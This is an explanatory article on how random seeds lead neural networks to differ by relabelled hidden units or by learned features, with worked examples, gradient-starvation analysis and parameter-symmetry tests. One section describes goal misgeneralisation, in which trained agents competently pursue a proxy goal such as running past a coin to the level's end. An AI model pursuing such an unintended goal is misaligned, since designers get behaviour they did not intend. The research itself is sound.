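# Relabelled hidden units and different learned features: two kinds of symmetry breaking across neural network training seeds

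## What a random seed changes, and two ways a symmetry can break

Artificial neural networks are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes on examples. Training starts from random values, so two networks with the same design and examples end up with different numbers if their starting values differ. Sometimes the only difference is the order of their parts, which does not affect what the networks do. In other cases, the networks rely on different properties of the examples, and their outputs diverge when the inputs change. Both are cases of symmetry breaking, the physics term for when a situation favours none of several options and a small accident determines which one occurs, but a different symmetry breaks in each.

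### A small network and its seed

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, describe a network as a recipe for computing a function out of many simple units. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, and its response depends on how the sum compares with a threshold. Numbers called weights set how strongly each signal counts in the sum, and large networks have billions of them. In a basic network with one hidden layer, the inputs feed a row of hidden units, which feed the output.

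Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, called the loss. When the right answer is a number, the loss can be the squared difference between that number and the network's output, averaged over the examples. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, a standard choice, given in course notes from Oregon State University, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Gradient descent calculates, for all the weights at once, how much a slight increase in each would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

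The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the seed also determined which mazes the system trained on.

Training needs the randomness. Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* explains why with a layer whose hidden units all start from identical weights. Every unit computes the same output and receives the same gradient, so the units stay identical throughout training, and a layer of 256 units is no more expressive than a layer with one. In a check on 16 units, the largest difference between two units' gradients was 0.00 from a constant start. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.21 across four random starts, which is enough for the units to begin specializing.

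### What it means to break a symmetry

In modern science, a symmetry is an operation that leaves something unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) gives the example of a figure that looks the same after reflection swaps its left and right halves. Its example of symmetry breaking is a vertical stick with a force pressing straight down on the top. Under a mild force, the stick stays upright and looks the same from every side. Above a critical force, the upright position becomes unstable and the stick bends. Nothing in the set-up favours one direction over another, so a tiny push determines which way it bends. The bent stick no longer looks the same from every side, but rotating it gives another possible outcome, so the set of all possible outcomes is still symmetric.

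The seed is like the tiny push that sets which way the stick bends. How much the direction matters depends on the surroundings. In an empty room, a stick bent north and a stick bent east look the same when each is seen from the matching viewpoint. If the room has a window on the north side, only the first stick bends toward it, so the direction matters even though the window had no effect on the bending.

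### Swapping hidden units, swapping features

Suppose a network has to score objects, and the only object worth a point in training is a yellow line. The network receives two inputs: *c*, which is 1 for a yellow object and 0 otherwise, and *s*, which is 1 for a line and 0 otherwise. In training it meets yellow lines (*c* = 1, *s* = 1, right answer 1), empty floor (*c* = 0, *s* = 0, right answer 0) and nothing else. Colour and shape are both features here, a feature being a property of the input from which a network can predict the right answer. Give the network two hidden units, each of which passes on its weighted sum when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The whole function is then

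f(*c*, *s*) = v₁ · max(0, a₁*c* + b₁*s*) + v₂ · max(0, a₂*c* + b₂*s*)

Here are four hand-picked settings of the six weights. All four have a loss of zero on the training examples.

| Network | Unit 1 (a₁, b₁, v₁) | Unit 2 (a₂, b₂, v₂) | Yellow line | Yellow gem | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0, 6 | 0.4, 0, −5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4, 0, −5 | 0.5, 0, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0.5, 6 | 0, 0.4, −5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
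| D | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Networks A and B differ by a relabelling, in which the two hidden units swap places and keep all their connections. The output adds the same two terms in the other order, so it is the same for every input. This symmetry comes from the way people write a network down and has nothing to do with yellow lines.

Network C has the same units in the same places as A, but each responds to shape where A's responds to colour. If the incoming weights are arranged in a grid with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input, relabelling exchanges rows (along with the outgoing weights), while going from A to C exchanges columns. Exchanging columns has the same effect as keeping A's weights and swapping its inputs *c* and *s*. This symmetry belongs to the training data, where *c* and *s* are always equal and the exchange makes no difference. On a yellow gem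 or a red line they are unequal, and the output flips. Gems and red lines are off-distribution, meaning inputs of a kind that did not occur in training, and on them A and C show a behavioural difference, meaning a difference in outputs on at least some inputs.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Under its strictest definition, a systematic change *g* to all the weights θ of a network is a parameter symmetry if f(*g*·θ, *x*) = f(θ, *x*) for every possible input *x*. Relabelling is the most familiar of several such changes. The looser definitions require only that the outputs stay the same on a given batch of data, or that an average stays the same over a given distribution. Exchanging the columns meets these weaker requirements for yellow lines and empty floor. The paper points out that networks related in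 this weaker way should perform alike on data from that distribution, but that this is not guaranteed for data from another.

In this example, comparing raw weights is misleading about which networks are alike. The straight-line distance over all six weights is 15.6 between A and B, which never disagree, but only 0.9 between A and C, which disagree on every gem and every red line. These weights were chosen to make the point, but the problem is real. A layer of 256 hidden units has more than 10⁵⁰⁶ possible orderings, and each new seed produces one of them by chance. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), separate training runs often give a layer essentially the same features and differ mainly in which unit carries which feature. The starting weights determine that assignment. Two seeds can therefore produce networks that are the same for most purposes, even though their weights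 look unrelated.

Real features are rarely as evenly matched as *c* and *s*. Even when two features both work perfectly in training, one may be much easier to learn. Colour, for example, is present in the pixel values, while a network has to work out shape from many pixels together. The seeds may therefore split unevenly between the features, or all favour the same one. Seeds do sometimes lead to different preferences, however. Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained maze agents on a yellow line, changing only the seed, and got agents that favoured different objects in the same test. They traced much of this split to the colour channel each agent relied on rather than to shape as such.

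### Same outputs, different workings

Network D fits neither description. Its outputs equal A's on every input, yet no relabelling of hidden units turns A into D. In A, both hidden units respond to colour, and their contributions partly cancel. In D, only one unit affects the output, because the other, which responds to shape, has an outgoing weight of zero. Someone recording D's hidden units would find that one responds to shape and might wrongly conclude that D uses shape to compute its output.

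Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far such differences can go in networks with one hidden layer whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. The function of such a network is the product of two weight matrices, W₂W₁. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the product unchanged but can completely change the activity of the hidden layer. For a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they could choose weights that solved it perfectly while the hidden responses to the items formed the shape of an elephant. If the network must tolerate noise in its own weights, its hidden activity has to reflect the structure of the task, but tolerating noise in the inputs does not require this.

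Ordinary training also produces such differences. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) trained to track whether the number of ones so far was even or odd. All 30 had perfect accuracy. To find the hidden units that carried the running answer, the researchers copied the activity of a set of units from one sequence into the network as it processed another, then checked whether the output matched the answer for the first sequence. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models that differed only in their seed varied in the same way, with two or three components carrying the answer under a stricter threshold.

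Perfect accuracy on one task does not guarantee identical outputs on every input, so some of these networks may also disagree on inputs that nobody tried. He and colleagues do give a case of exact equivalence, in which a network with feedback loops and a chain without them are built to have the same input-output relation at a fixed delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish the two, but recording a single interior unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

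If two networks produce the same outputs, their internal differences don't affect their present behaviour, but they might affect later behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each maps a pixel's position to a colour, so the picture shows the output for every possible input. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from gradient descent, so they differ in more than their seed. The evolved network's internal organisation was far more orderly. In the other, the handling of a single concept was spread across disconnected pieces that were entangled with unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that such disorder hampers further learning.

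### When a different feature amounts to a different goal

Network C gives a red line one point and a yellow gem none. Calling that a goal would be a stretch, since the network only scores objects. The word is more useful for an agent, a system that takes a series of actions in an environment and that reinforcement learning trains to collect more reward. In a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, an agent that relies on colour may avoid every dead end and reach the gem. If its designers wanted it to seek lines, it has navigated efficiently to the wrong object.

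*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability failure. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible in the new environment and gets stuck or wanders about. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but acts as though it were maximising a reward other than the intended one. The paper's best-known example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses to explain the idea, is an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles. Reaching the end was its proxy goal, meaning a goal that earned full reward in training but differs from the intended one elsewhere.

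The formal version compares two explanations of the agent's path: that the agent is pursuing a reward, or that it is following a fixed procedure with no aim. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when the first explanation makes the observed paths more probable, on average, while the intended reward stays low. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also includes robust capability on the new inputs in its definition. So if one seed yields an agent that reaches the gem and another yields an agent that bumps into walls, the two behave differently, but there is no evidence yet that they have different goals. For this reason, Ramanauskas and Şimşek score an agent's competence separately from its preference between objects.

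Whether a goal is wrong depends on what the designers meant, and a yellow line in training doesn't reveal whether they wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines. The agent's goal can also be ambiguous, because several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. An agent that runs to the end of the level could equally be running towards the tall wall there, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation. No one can yet reliably predict which goal will emerge. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the field still lacks a predictive account of how these behaviours arise, and looks for one in a toy setting.

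When several trained networks have equal training scores but different weights, they may differ in the order of the same hidden units, in how they compute the same outputs, or in which feature they rely on, perhaps in the service of a different goal. Telling these differences apart is hard in practice. A single input on which two networks disagree proves that they behave differently, but agreement on a thousand inputs does little to show that they would agree on others if colour and shape go together in all thousand. An exact match after reordering the hidden units would prove that two networks behave the same on every input, but separately trained networks almost never match exactly, and a near match needs interpreting.

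## How training settles which unit does what and which feature wins

Gradient descent cannot break a symmetry by itself. If swapping two parts of a network never changes the training loss, and the two parts start with equal weights, every step changes both equally, so they stay equal. This keeps identical hidden units identical, and the same is true of two features that always occur together in the training data. In both cases, something else has to introduce a small initial difference, and the network's design then determines whether that difference shrinks or grows.

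### Why identical units stay identical

Take the two-unit network that scores yellow lines, with incoming weights aᵢ (colour) and bᵢ (shape) and outgoing weights vᵢ. On a yellow line, a unit with positive incoming weights passes on aᵢ + bᵢ. With the squared loss (f − 1)², where f is the network's output, the gradients are

∂L/∂aᵢ = ∂L/∂bᵢ = 2(f − 1)vᵢ

∂L/∂vᵢ = 2(f − 1)(aᵢ + bᵢ)

The factor 2(f − 1) is the same for both units, and everything else in a unit's gradient depends only on its own weights. Empty floor contributes nothing to the gradient, because both inputs are zero there. If both units start at a = b = 0.2 and v = 0.5, the output is 0.4, which gives a gradient of −0.6 for every incoming weight and −0.48 for both outgoing weights. A step of size 0.1 takes both units to a = b = 0.26 and v = 0.548. They are still identical, so every later step also changes them equally.

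The trained network gives a yellow line its full point. It gives a yellow gem and a red line exactly half a point each, because a and b stayed equal too. The start did not favour either unit or either feature, and training preserved both symmetries.

Shuffling the examples would not have separated the two units, since each example moves both equally, but unequal outgoing weights would have. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) point out in *Beyond Signal Propagation* that two units that compute the same thing still drift apart if the next layer weights them differently. The units are interchangeable only if their outgoing weights match as well.

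### How small the push can be

Blumenfeld and colleagues then asked how much randomness a large network needs. They built an image classifier, ConstNet, in which almost all the weights start at zero and all the units in a layer start by computing the same thing. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. The network reached 24.79% accuracy when every calculation was forced to be exactly repeatable, and 95.37% when the graphics processor ran on its default settings. The same design with ordinary random starting weights reached 95.40%.

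The default settings matter because a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that varies from run to run. It rounds each intermediate sum, so a different order gives a slightly different total. These rounding differences were the only thing separating the units, yet in almost all layers the correlation between different units' weights fell from its maximum to about the same level as after a random start.

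Even with this push, training on some hardware stayed at 10% accuracy for an unpredictable number of passes through the data before improving, and at high learning rates (large steps) it failed completely. Small differences between units also have to survive as they pass through the network. In a second design with 13 adjustable layers, Blumenfeld and colleagues set some layers to average all their inputs at the start of training, which washes out differences between units. Accuracy was 94.05% with no such layers, 87.85% with five and 44.89% with seven.

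Two training runs from the same seed can end with different weights unless the software forces repeatable arithmetic.

### How a unit gets its role

Random starting weights also determine what each unit ends up doing. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) shows this for a single hidden unit that initially responds to examples of two classes. A positive outgoing weight makes the unit count towards class 1 and a negative one towards class 2. The two classes push the unit in opposite directions during training. Unless the starting values are exactly balanced, its response to one class falls to zero, and from then on it responds only to the other.

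In one example, the unit starts with a response of 0.1 to each class and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and it ends up with class 1. In another, it starts with responses of 0.2 to class 1 and 0.9 to class 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.2, and it ends up with class 2, although its outgoing weight initially favoured class 1. A unit that initially responds to no example receives no gradient and never changes.

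With a new seed, different units end up in each role, which by itself is only a relabelling.

### A contest between two equally good features

Which feature a network relies on is a separate question, and the small network above is poorly suited to studying it. Colour and shape feed into the same hidden units and have equal values in every training example, so aᵢ and bᵢ always receive the same gradient and the difference between them never changes. One feature's lead can grow only if each feature has its own path through the network, as when some units detect colour and others detect shape.

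Suppose, then, that a network sorts objects into two classes, and that colour and shape each indicate the class perfectly in every training example. Each feature has its own chain of weights, and the product of those weights is the feature's strength, w. The score in favour of the right class is m = w₁ + w₂, and the network gives that class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). With the logarithmic loss, the loss falls as m rises at the rate

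g = 1/(1 + eᵐ)

The error signal, g, is one minus the probability the network assigns to the right class. It is about one half when the network assigns both classes similar probabilities, and close to zero once the right class has a probability near one. Both features occur in every example, so both receive the same g throughout training. To keep the algebra short, we assume that the steps are very small and that all the weights in one feature's chain have the same value, u.

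In a linear model the chain is a single weight, so w = u. Both strengths grow at the rate g, so the gap between them stays constant and matters less as they grow.

With two layers, w = u². The gradient for each weight is g times the other weight in the chain, so u grows at the rate ug and w at the rate 2wg. Each feature now grows in proportion to its strength, so the stronger one grows faster but the ratio of the strengths stays constant. Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived the same law, with an extra factor for the size of the input, for a two-layer network trained on one repeated example per class.

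With three layers, w = u³. Each weight's gradient is g times the product of the other two, so u grows at the rate u²g and w at the rate 3w^(4/3)g. Because w's growth rate rises more than in proportion to w, the larger feature's lead widens. The exact growth is easy to work out because 1/u falls at the rate g for both features, so the difference between their values of 1/u stays constant.

If colour starts with u = 0.11 and shape with u = 0.10, their values of 1/u differ by 10 − 9.09 = 0.91. When colour reaches a strength of 1, its 1/u is 1, so shape's 1/u is 1 + 0.91 = 1.91 and its strength is 1/1.91³, or 0.14. The ratio of strengths has grown from 1.33 to 6.96. The table compares the three cases. The last two columns describe the network when it gives the right class a probability of 99% on training examples, and the final column shows its response to an object whose colour points to one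 class and whose shape points to the other.

| Layers | Growth of w | Ratio at start | Ratio when colour reaches 1 | Ratio at 99% confidence | Probability of colour's class in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.004 | 50% |
| 2 | 2wg | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 61% |
| 3 | 3w^(4/3)g | 1.33 | 6.96 | 15.2 | 98% |

All three networks are equally confident on the training data. On an object whose features point to different answers, the linear network gives both answers about equal probability, while the three-layer network gives nearly all the probability to one. A seed that gave shape the 10% head start would have produced a three-layer network just as confident in the opposite answer.

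The size of the starting weights matters as well as their ratio, because smaller weights give the lead more time to grow. If the three-layer case starts at 0.011 and 0.010, which is the same 10% lead, colour is more than 1,000 times as strong as shape when colour reaches 1.

The choice of loss matters less, because the difference in 1/u stays fixed however g changes, as long as both features share the same g. With the squared loss and a target score of 1, as in the yellow-line task, training from u = 0.11 and u = 0.10 would stop at strengths of about 0.87 and 0.13, so the network would give a yellow gem 0.87 points and a red line 0.13.

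This illustrative calculation makes strong assumptions. In real networks, the chains overlap, the weights along a chain are unequal, and the steps are large and noisy. Even so, a tiny chance difference can still become a large difference in behaviour only if a feature's growth is more than proportional to its current strength.

### Why the losing feature stays unlearned

In the three-layer case, shape would have reached a strength of 1 only about 11% later than colour did if the error signal had stayed constant. But the signal fades as colour's strength rises. The difference in 1/u between the two features is fixed, so shape can reach 1 only when colour's u reaches 11, which means a colour strength of 1,331. By then g is about e⁻¹³³², which is too small for a computer to register, so training for longer would not help.

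Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation. They described it for features that differ in how often they occur. Once a network classifies most examples correctly using the common feature, those examples contribute almost no gradient, so a rarer feature that is just as informative gets too little gradient for the network to learn it.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane that belong to two interlocking, crescent-shaped classes. A network with 500 hidden units normally learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. After this change, the network used almost only horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods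 for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

The paper also formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens under the logarithmic loss when two features have unequal strengths and the training examples couple them. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is a good approximation for extremely wide networks. The theorem covers a stronger feature suppressing a weaker one, but does not explain how chance determines which of two equally strong features suppresses the other. Chance has little effect in such a linear setting anyway, as the first row of the table suggests.

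*Gradient Starvation* penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which restored the curved boundary. This would not help shape in the contest above, because the penalty would change only the shared g, and the difference in 1/u is the same for every g. Changing how the network's output is scored cannot distinguish between two features that agree on every training example.

### The multi-view theorem

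The contest above had two features and no spare units. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proved a similar result for networks with many units and many classes. They wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks that differ only in their seed (an ensemble) noticeably improves accuracy, even though each network already fits the training data perfectly and all have nearly the same test accuracy.

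Allen-Zhu and Li's answer starts from data in which each class has two features of its own, as a car might have wheels and headlights. Each image is a collection of patches, a few of which contain features while the rest contain noise. In most images, which they call multi-view, both features of the class appear at full strength. In a small fraction μ of images, called single-view, one randomly picked feature appears at full strength and the other is almost absent, like the wheels of a car that faces the camera.

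The network has one hidden layer, with a separate group of units for each class. Each unit's response depends on how strongly its incoming weights match each patch. The response is nearly flat for weak matches, where it is proportional to the *q*th power of the match, and linear for strong ones. The proof requires *q* to be at least 3. The weights start small and random, and gradient descent minimises the logarithmic loss.

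Which feature wins depends on each feature's best match at the start of training, where the best match is the largest overlap between the feature and the incoming weights of any unit in the class's group. Early in training, the best match grows at a rate proportional to its own (*q* − 1)th power. This is the law that u follows in the three-layer contest when *q* = 3, and a lead widens even faster when *q* = 4, the value in the main theorems. The network has only two layers, so the amplification comes from the curve in the units' response. The feature with the better initial match grows first, and the other stays near its starting level.

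Random starting weights favour no direction, so if the two features are equally strong in the data, each has the better initial match with probability one half. Every class has its own group of units, so the outcome for each class is independent of the others. With ten classes there are 1,024 equally likely combinations, and networks trained from two different seeds will on average learn the same feature for half of the classes.

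Allen-Zhu and Li use a simplified case with two classes to show what happens to images that lack the chosen feature. For each class, 80% of the images have both features, 10% have only the first and 10% only the second. Suppose that a network has settled on wheels for cars:

1. It soon classifies every car with visible wheels confidently. These are 90% of the cars, and their error signal fades.
2. The other 10% show only headlights and still produce a signal, but they are too few to raise the headlight feature from its low starting level.
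3. The network instead memorises these images by the random noise in their patches, and its training accuracy reaches 100%.
4. A new car that shows only headlights has different noise, so the network gets it wrong. Test accuracy is about 90%.

The general theorem states that, when the number of classes is large enough, a single network almost certainly fits its training data perfectly and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. It misclassifies about half of the single-view images, whichever features it learned. Networks that rely on different features can therefore have practically the same accuracy and differ only in which images they get wrong.

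An ensemble recovers both features because its networks miss different ones. On a car that shows only headlights, the networks that learned headlights give "car" a strong score, while the others give no class a strong score, so the average favours "car". If each network is equally likely to learn either feature, the chance that all of ten networks miss a given feature is 1 in 1,024. By the theorem, the ensemble's test error is at most 0.001μ.

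A single network could have learned both features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this using distillation, in which they train a new network of the same design to reproduce the ensemble's graded outputs as well as the bare labels. The new network reaches the same low error as the ensemble. The original networks also had room for the second feature, but they stopped receiving a signal to learn it once they predicted the labels correctly. The graded outputs continue to provide that signal.

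### How well the theorem fits real networks

Some of the evidence from real image classifiers is consistent with this picture. On CIFAR-100, ten networks of one design averaged 76.38% accuracy, their ensemble reached 81.13%, and a single network distilled from the ensemble reached 79.03%. When Allen-Zhu and Li joined ten such networks into one large network and trained it as a whole, it reached only 73.18%, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. A shared error signal would explain the difference, since it fades for all ten parts as soon as any of them classifies an example correctly.

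Another test limited the information available to each network by training it on only one eighth of the channels from the middle of a trained network. In one design, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, while their ensemble's fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. This suggests that the images contain several alternative sets of clues and that separate networks can pick up different ones. Different seeds alone do not produce the effect. Averaging ten networks brought almost no gain on synthetic data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which offer no such alternatives.

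In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested a further prediction. A network trained to match another of the same design should learn the other's features and add some of its own, so repeating the procedure should keep improving accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it mostly did not. In one typical series, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80% after the first round, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. Only two of their twelve settings improved in every round. They suggest that the first round helps instead because the network settles in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

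The theory predicts shrinking gains. If each round made a fresh, even draw, the share of missing features would halve every time, so a first gain of 0.23 points would be followed by a second of about 0.12. Pham and colleagues instead saw a loss of 0.22. These differences are not much larger than the spread between repeated runs, so the result is only weak evidence against multi-view data as the whole explanation of what happens on CIFAR-10, and it does not affect the proof itself.

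Several of the proof's assumptions may also fail in a given network. One is that single-view images are rare. If many training examples contain only one of the features, their error signal persists and pushes the network to learn both. The yellow-line task has no such examples, so nothing in training penalises reliance on one feature, and the argument for a one-sided network should be stronger. But the theorem bounds errors only on new images of the same kinds as the training set, so it does not cover off-distribution images such as a red line or a yellow gem.

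For the odds to be even, the two features must also be equally strong in the data. If one is stronger, chance matters less, but the weaker one can still win.

How much training amplifies an early lead depends on the network's design and starting weights. Ordinary hidden units, which pass on any positive sum unchanged, lack the flat region that the proof relies on, so the faster-than-proportional growth has to come from depth. An early lead may hardly grow if the starting weights are large, or if the network is so wide that it behaves almost linearly. Real features also share units. If the same edge detectors help to recognise both wheels and headlights, learning one feature strengthens the other too, so the winner's advantage is smaller.

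Reinforcement learning departs further from the model because an agent's movements determine what it encounters next, whereas a classifier sees the same examples whatever it has learned. An agent's early preference can therefore change its data as well as its weights. This makes the theorem's even odds a poor guide to how often a maze agent will come to favour yellow things over lines, so researchers have to measure that by training many seeds.

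## Which weight changes leave the function unchanged, and whether they matter later

Swapping hidden units is only one of many weight changes that leave a network's output the same on every input. Other such changes explain pairs like networks A and D, which always agree although no reordering of units turns one into the other. None of these changes matter unless the network is trained further. If training resumes, for example to adapt the network to a new task, some still don't matter, but others can even determine which feature the network comes to rely on.

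### A catalogue of parameter symmetries

Write *w* for a hidden unit's incoming weights, *v* for its outgoing weight and *b* for its bias, a constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum. For inputs *x* the sum is z = w·x + b, and a unit with response σ(z) contributes v·σ(z) to the output. The units so far have used σ(z) = max(0, z), or ReLU. Another common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer. These are the main ones:

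| Symmetry | Units | Change | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Any | Units swap places with all their connections | The same terms add up in another order |
| Rescaling | ReLU | (w, b, v) becomes (αw, αb, v/α), with α > 0 | max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) |
| Sign flip | tanh | (w, b, v) becomes (−w, −b, −v) | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| Duplication | Any | Several copies with the same w and b replace one unit | The copies' outgoing weights add up to v |
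| Cancelling group | Any | New units join, all with the same w and b | Their outgoing weights add up to zero |
| Reversal | ReLU | Some units change the sign of w and b | max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), and the leftover z terms cancel or other units supply them |

A layer of *n* units has *n*! orderings, which is about 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512 units. A second layer of the same size squares that number. Sign flips multiply the number of equivalent versions of a tanh layer by 2ⁿ, and every ReLU unit has infinitely many versions because it can be rescaled by any positive α. For example, unit 1 of network A could have incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 3 instead of 0.5 and 6. The smallest cancelling group is a single unit whose outgoing weight is zero, like the second unit of network D.

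Reversal is the least obvious of these. With a single input *x*, the function max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1) equals max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x + 1) − 2 for every *x*. At x = 0, both units in the first version are inactive and both in the second are active. Recording which units respond to which inputs would therefore give opposite results for two networks with identical outputs.

Larger networks have the symmetries of their parts. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, components called attention heads compare positions in a text using the product of two weight matrices. Zhao and colleagues explain that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. Whole attention heads can also swap places without changing the function. The matrix symmetry also exists in low-rank adaptation,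 which fine-tunes a language model by training only two small matrices, U and V, and adding their product UV to the model's weights. Two adapters can have very different entries in U and V and still make exactly the same change to the model.

Some ReLU networks have further symmetries that depend on their particular weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which these arise:

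- A unit may never switch on for any signal that the earlier layers can send it, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two connected units in consecutive layers may never be active together, which makes the weight between them irrelevant.
- A later layer may flatten distinctions that an earlier layer drew.
- The signals that reach a layer may all lie in a flat slice of the available space, which leaves room to tilt the next units' boundaries without changing any response.

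To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small network designs. For each setting, they counted the independent ways in which small weight changes could alter the function. If the count reaches its theoretical maximum, there is no sign of a hidden symmetry. Among networks with four layers of weights, 25% reached the maximum when the input and hidden layers were all 5 units wide, 48% when they were 10 wide, and 66% when they were 15 wide. With six layers, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. These networks were untrained, so the percentages may not carry over to trained ones. But they suggest that when reordering and rescaling fail to line up the weights of two deep networks, this is poor evidence that their functions differ.

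### A test for equivalence

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Theiss and colleagues give a criterion for whether any sequence of the catalogue's symmetries connects two weight settings. It uses the identity max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z, which splits each unit's response into a V-shaped part and a linear part. The crease of the V, where z = 0, is a line across the input plane when there are two inputs and a flat boundary of higher dimension when there are more.

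Two networks are equivalent if and only if they have the same total, β, for every crease and the same remainder, r. To get β for a crease, we multiply the length of each unit's incoming weights (bias included) by its outgoing weight, and add up the results for all units that share the crease. A crease that one network lacks has a total of zero in that network. The remainder r is the sum of the straight parts of all the units, plus the constant outputs of any units whose incoming weights are all zero.

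Both units of network A have their crease at *c* = 0, with a total of 0.5 × 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 and a remainder of ½*c*. Network D has the same total at *c* = 0 and the same remainder. Its shape unit adds a crease at *s* = 0, but the total there is zero, so A and D are equivalent. We can turn A into D by rescaling A's units so that both incoming weights are 1 and the outgoing weights are 3 and −2, merging them into one unit with outgoing weight 1, and adding a shape unit with outgoing weight zero. Network C has its total of 1 at *s* = 0, so it is not equivalent to the others.

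The slope of the output changes at each crease by an amount proportional to β. Two of these networks with different totals must therefore compute different functions, so the test detects every case of identical functions as well as every case of symmetry. This holds only for networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted inputs. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their catalogue is complete for other networks, since deeper ones can have hidden symmetries.

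### The same function with different activity

Theiss and colleagues also worked out how the symmetries affect activity in the hidden layer. Each unit has a response pattern, which is its list of responses to a chosen set of inputs. (The paper calls these patterns features, but they are not features like colour and shape.) Apart from reordering, every symmetry in the catalogue amounts to some combination of adding a pattern, duplicating one, scaling one, and the reverses of these operations.

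Weight changes that leave the function unchanged can still affect comparisons of networks by their activity. These comparisons often use a table of how similarly the hidden layer responds to each pair of inputs. To compute each entry, we multiply each unit's responses to the two inputs and add up the products over all units. Reordering the units doesn't change the table. Doubling a unit's responses makes its contribution four times as large, and adding a unit adds a contribution even if the output ignores that unit.

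Theiss and colleagues therefore split the table into an essential part, which comes from creases with a non-zero total, and an auxiliary part, which comes from everything else. To compute the function, a network needs at least one unit on each essential crease, but there is no limit on how strongly that unit responds. The auxiliary part can be almost anything, provided its effects on the output cancel.

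Theiss and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on XOR, a task with four training points. Each point has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each −1 or +1, and belongs to class 1 if their signs differ and class 0 if they match. The researchers trained 1,000 networks, each with two ReLU units, from different random starts. In 296 of them the loss fell below 10⁻¹². These networks fell into six types when those that differed only by relabelling or rescaling were counted as the same. In three types the output depended only on the difference x₂ − x₁, and in the other three only on the sum x₁ + x₂.

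This is a real case of different seeds leading to different features. In idealised form, all six types give the four training points identical scores. But the three types that use the difference score the point (0, 0) at −0.71, which puts it in class 0, while the three that use the sum score it at +0.71, which puts it in class 1. The clusters contain 140 networks that used the difference and 156 that used the sum. A nearly even split is expected because changing the sign of x₁ swaps the two classes and turns the difference into the sum, so the task favours neither.

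Networks from opposite families had nearly uncorrelated activity tables, but Theiss and colleagues showed that a table does not reliably identify the feature a network uses. They took a network from one family, added a unit copied from the other with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated it and scaled up the copies. The copies dominated the table without changing the output for any input. Such changes can make the tables of two networks with exactly the same function nearly uncorrelated, or those of two networks with different functions highly correlated.

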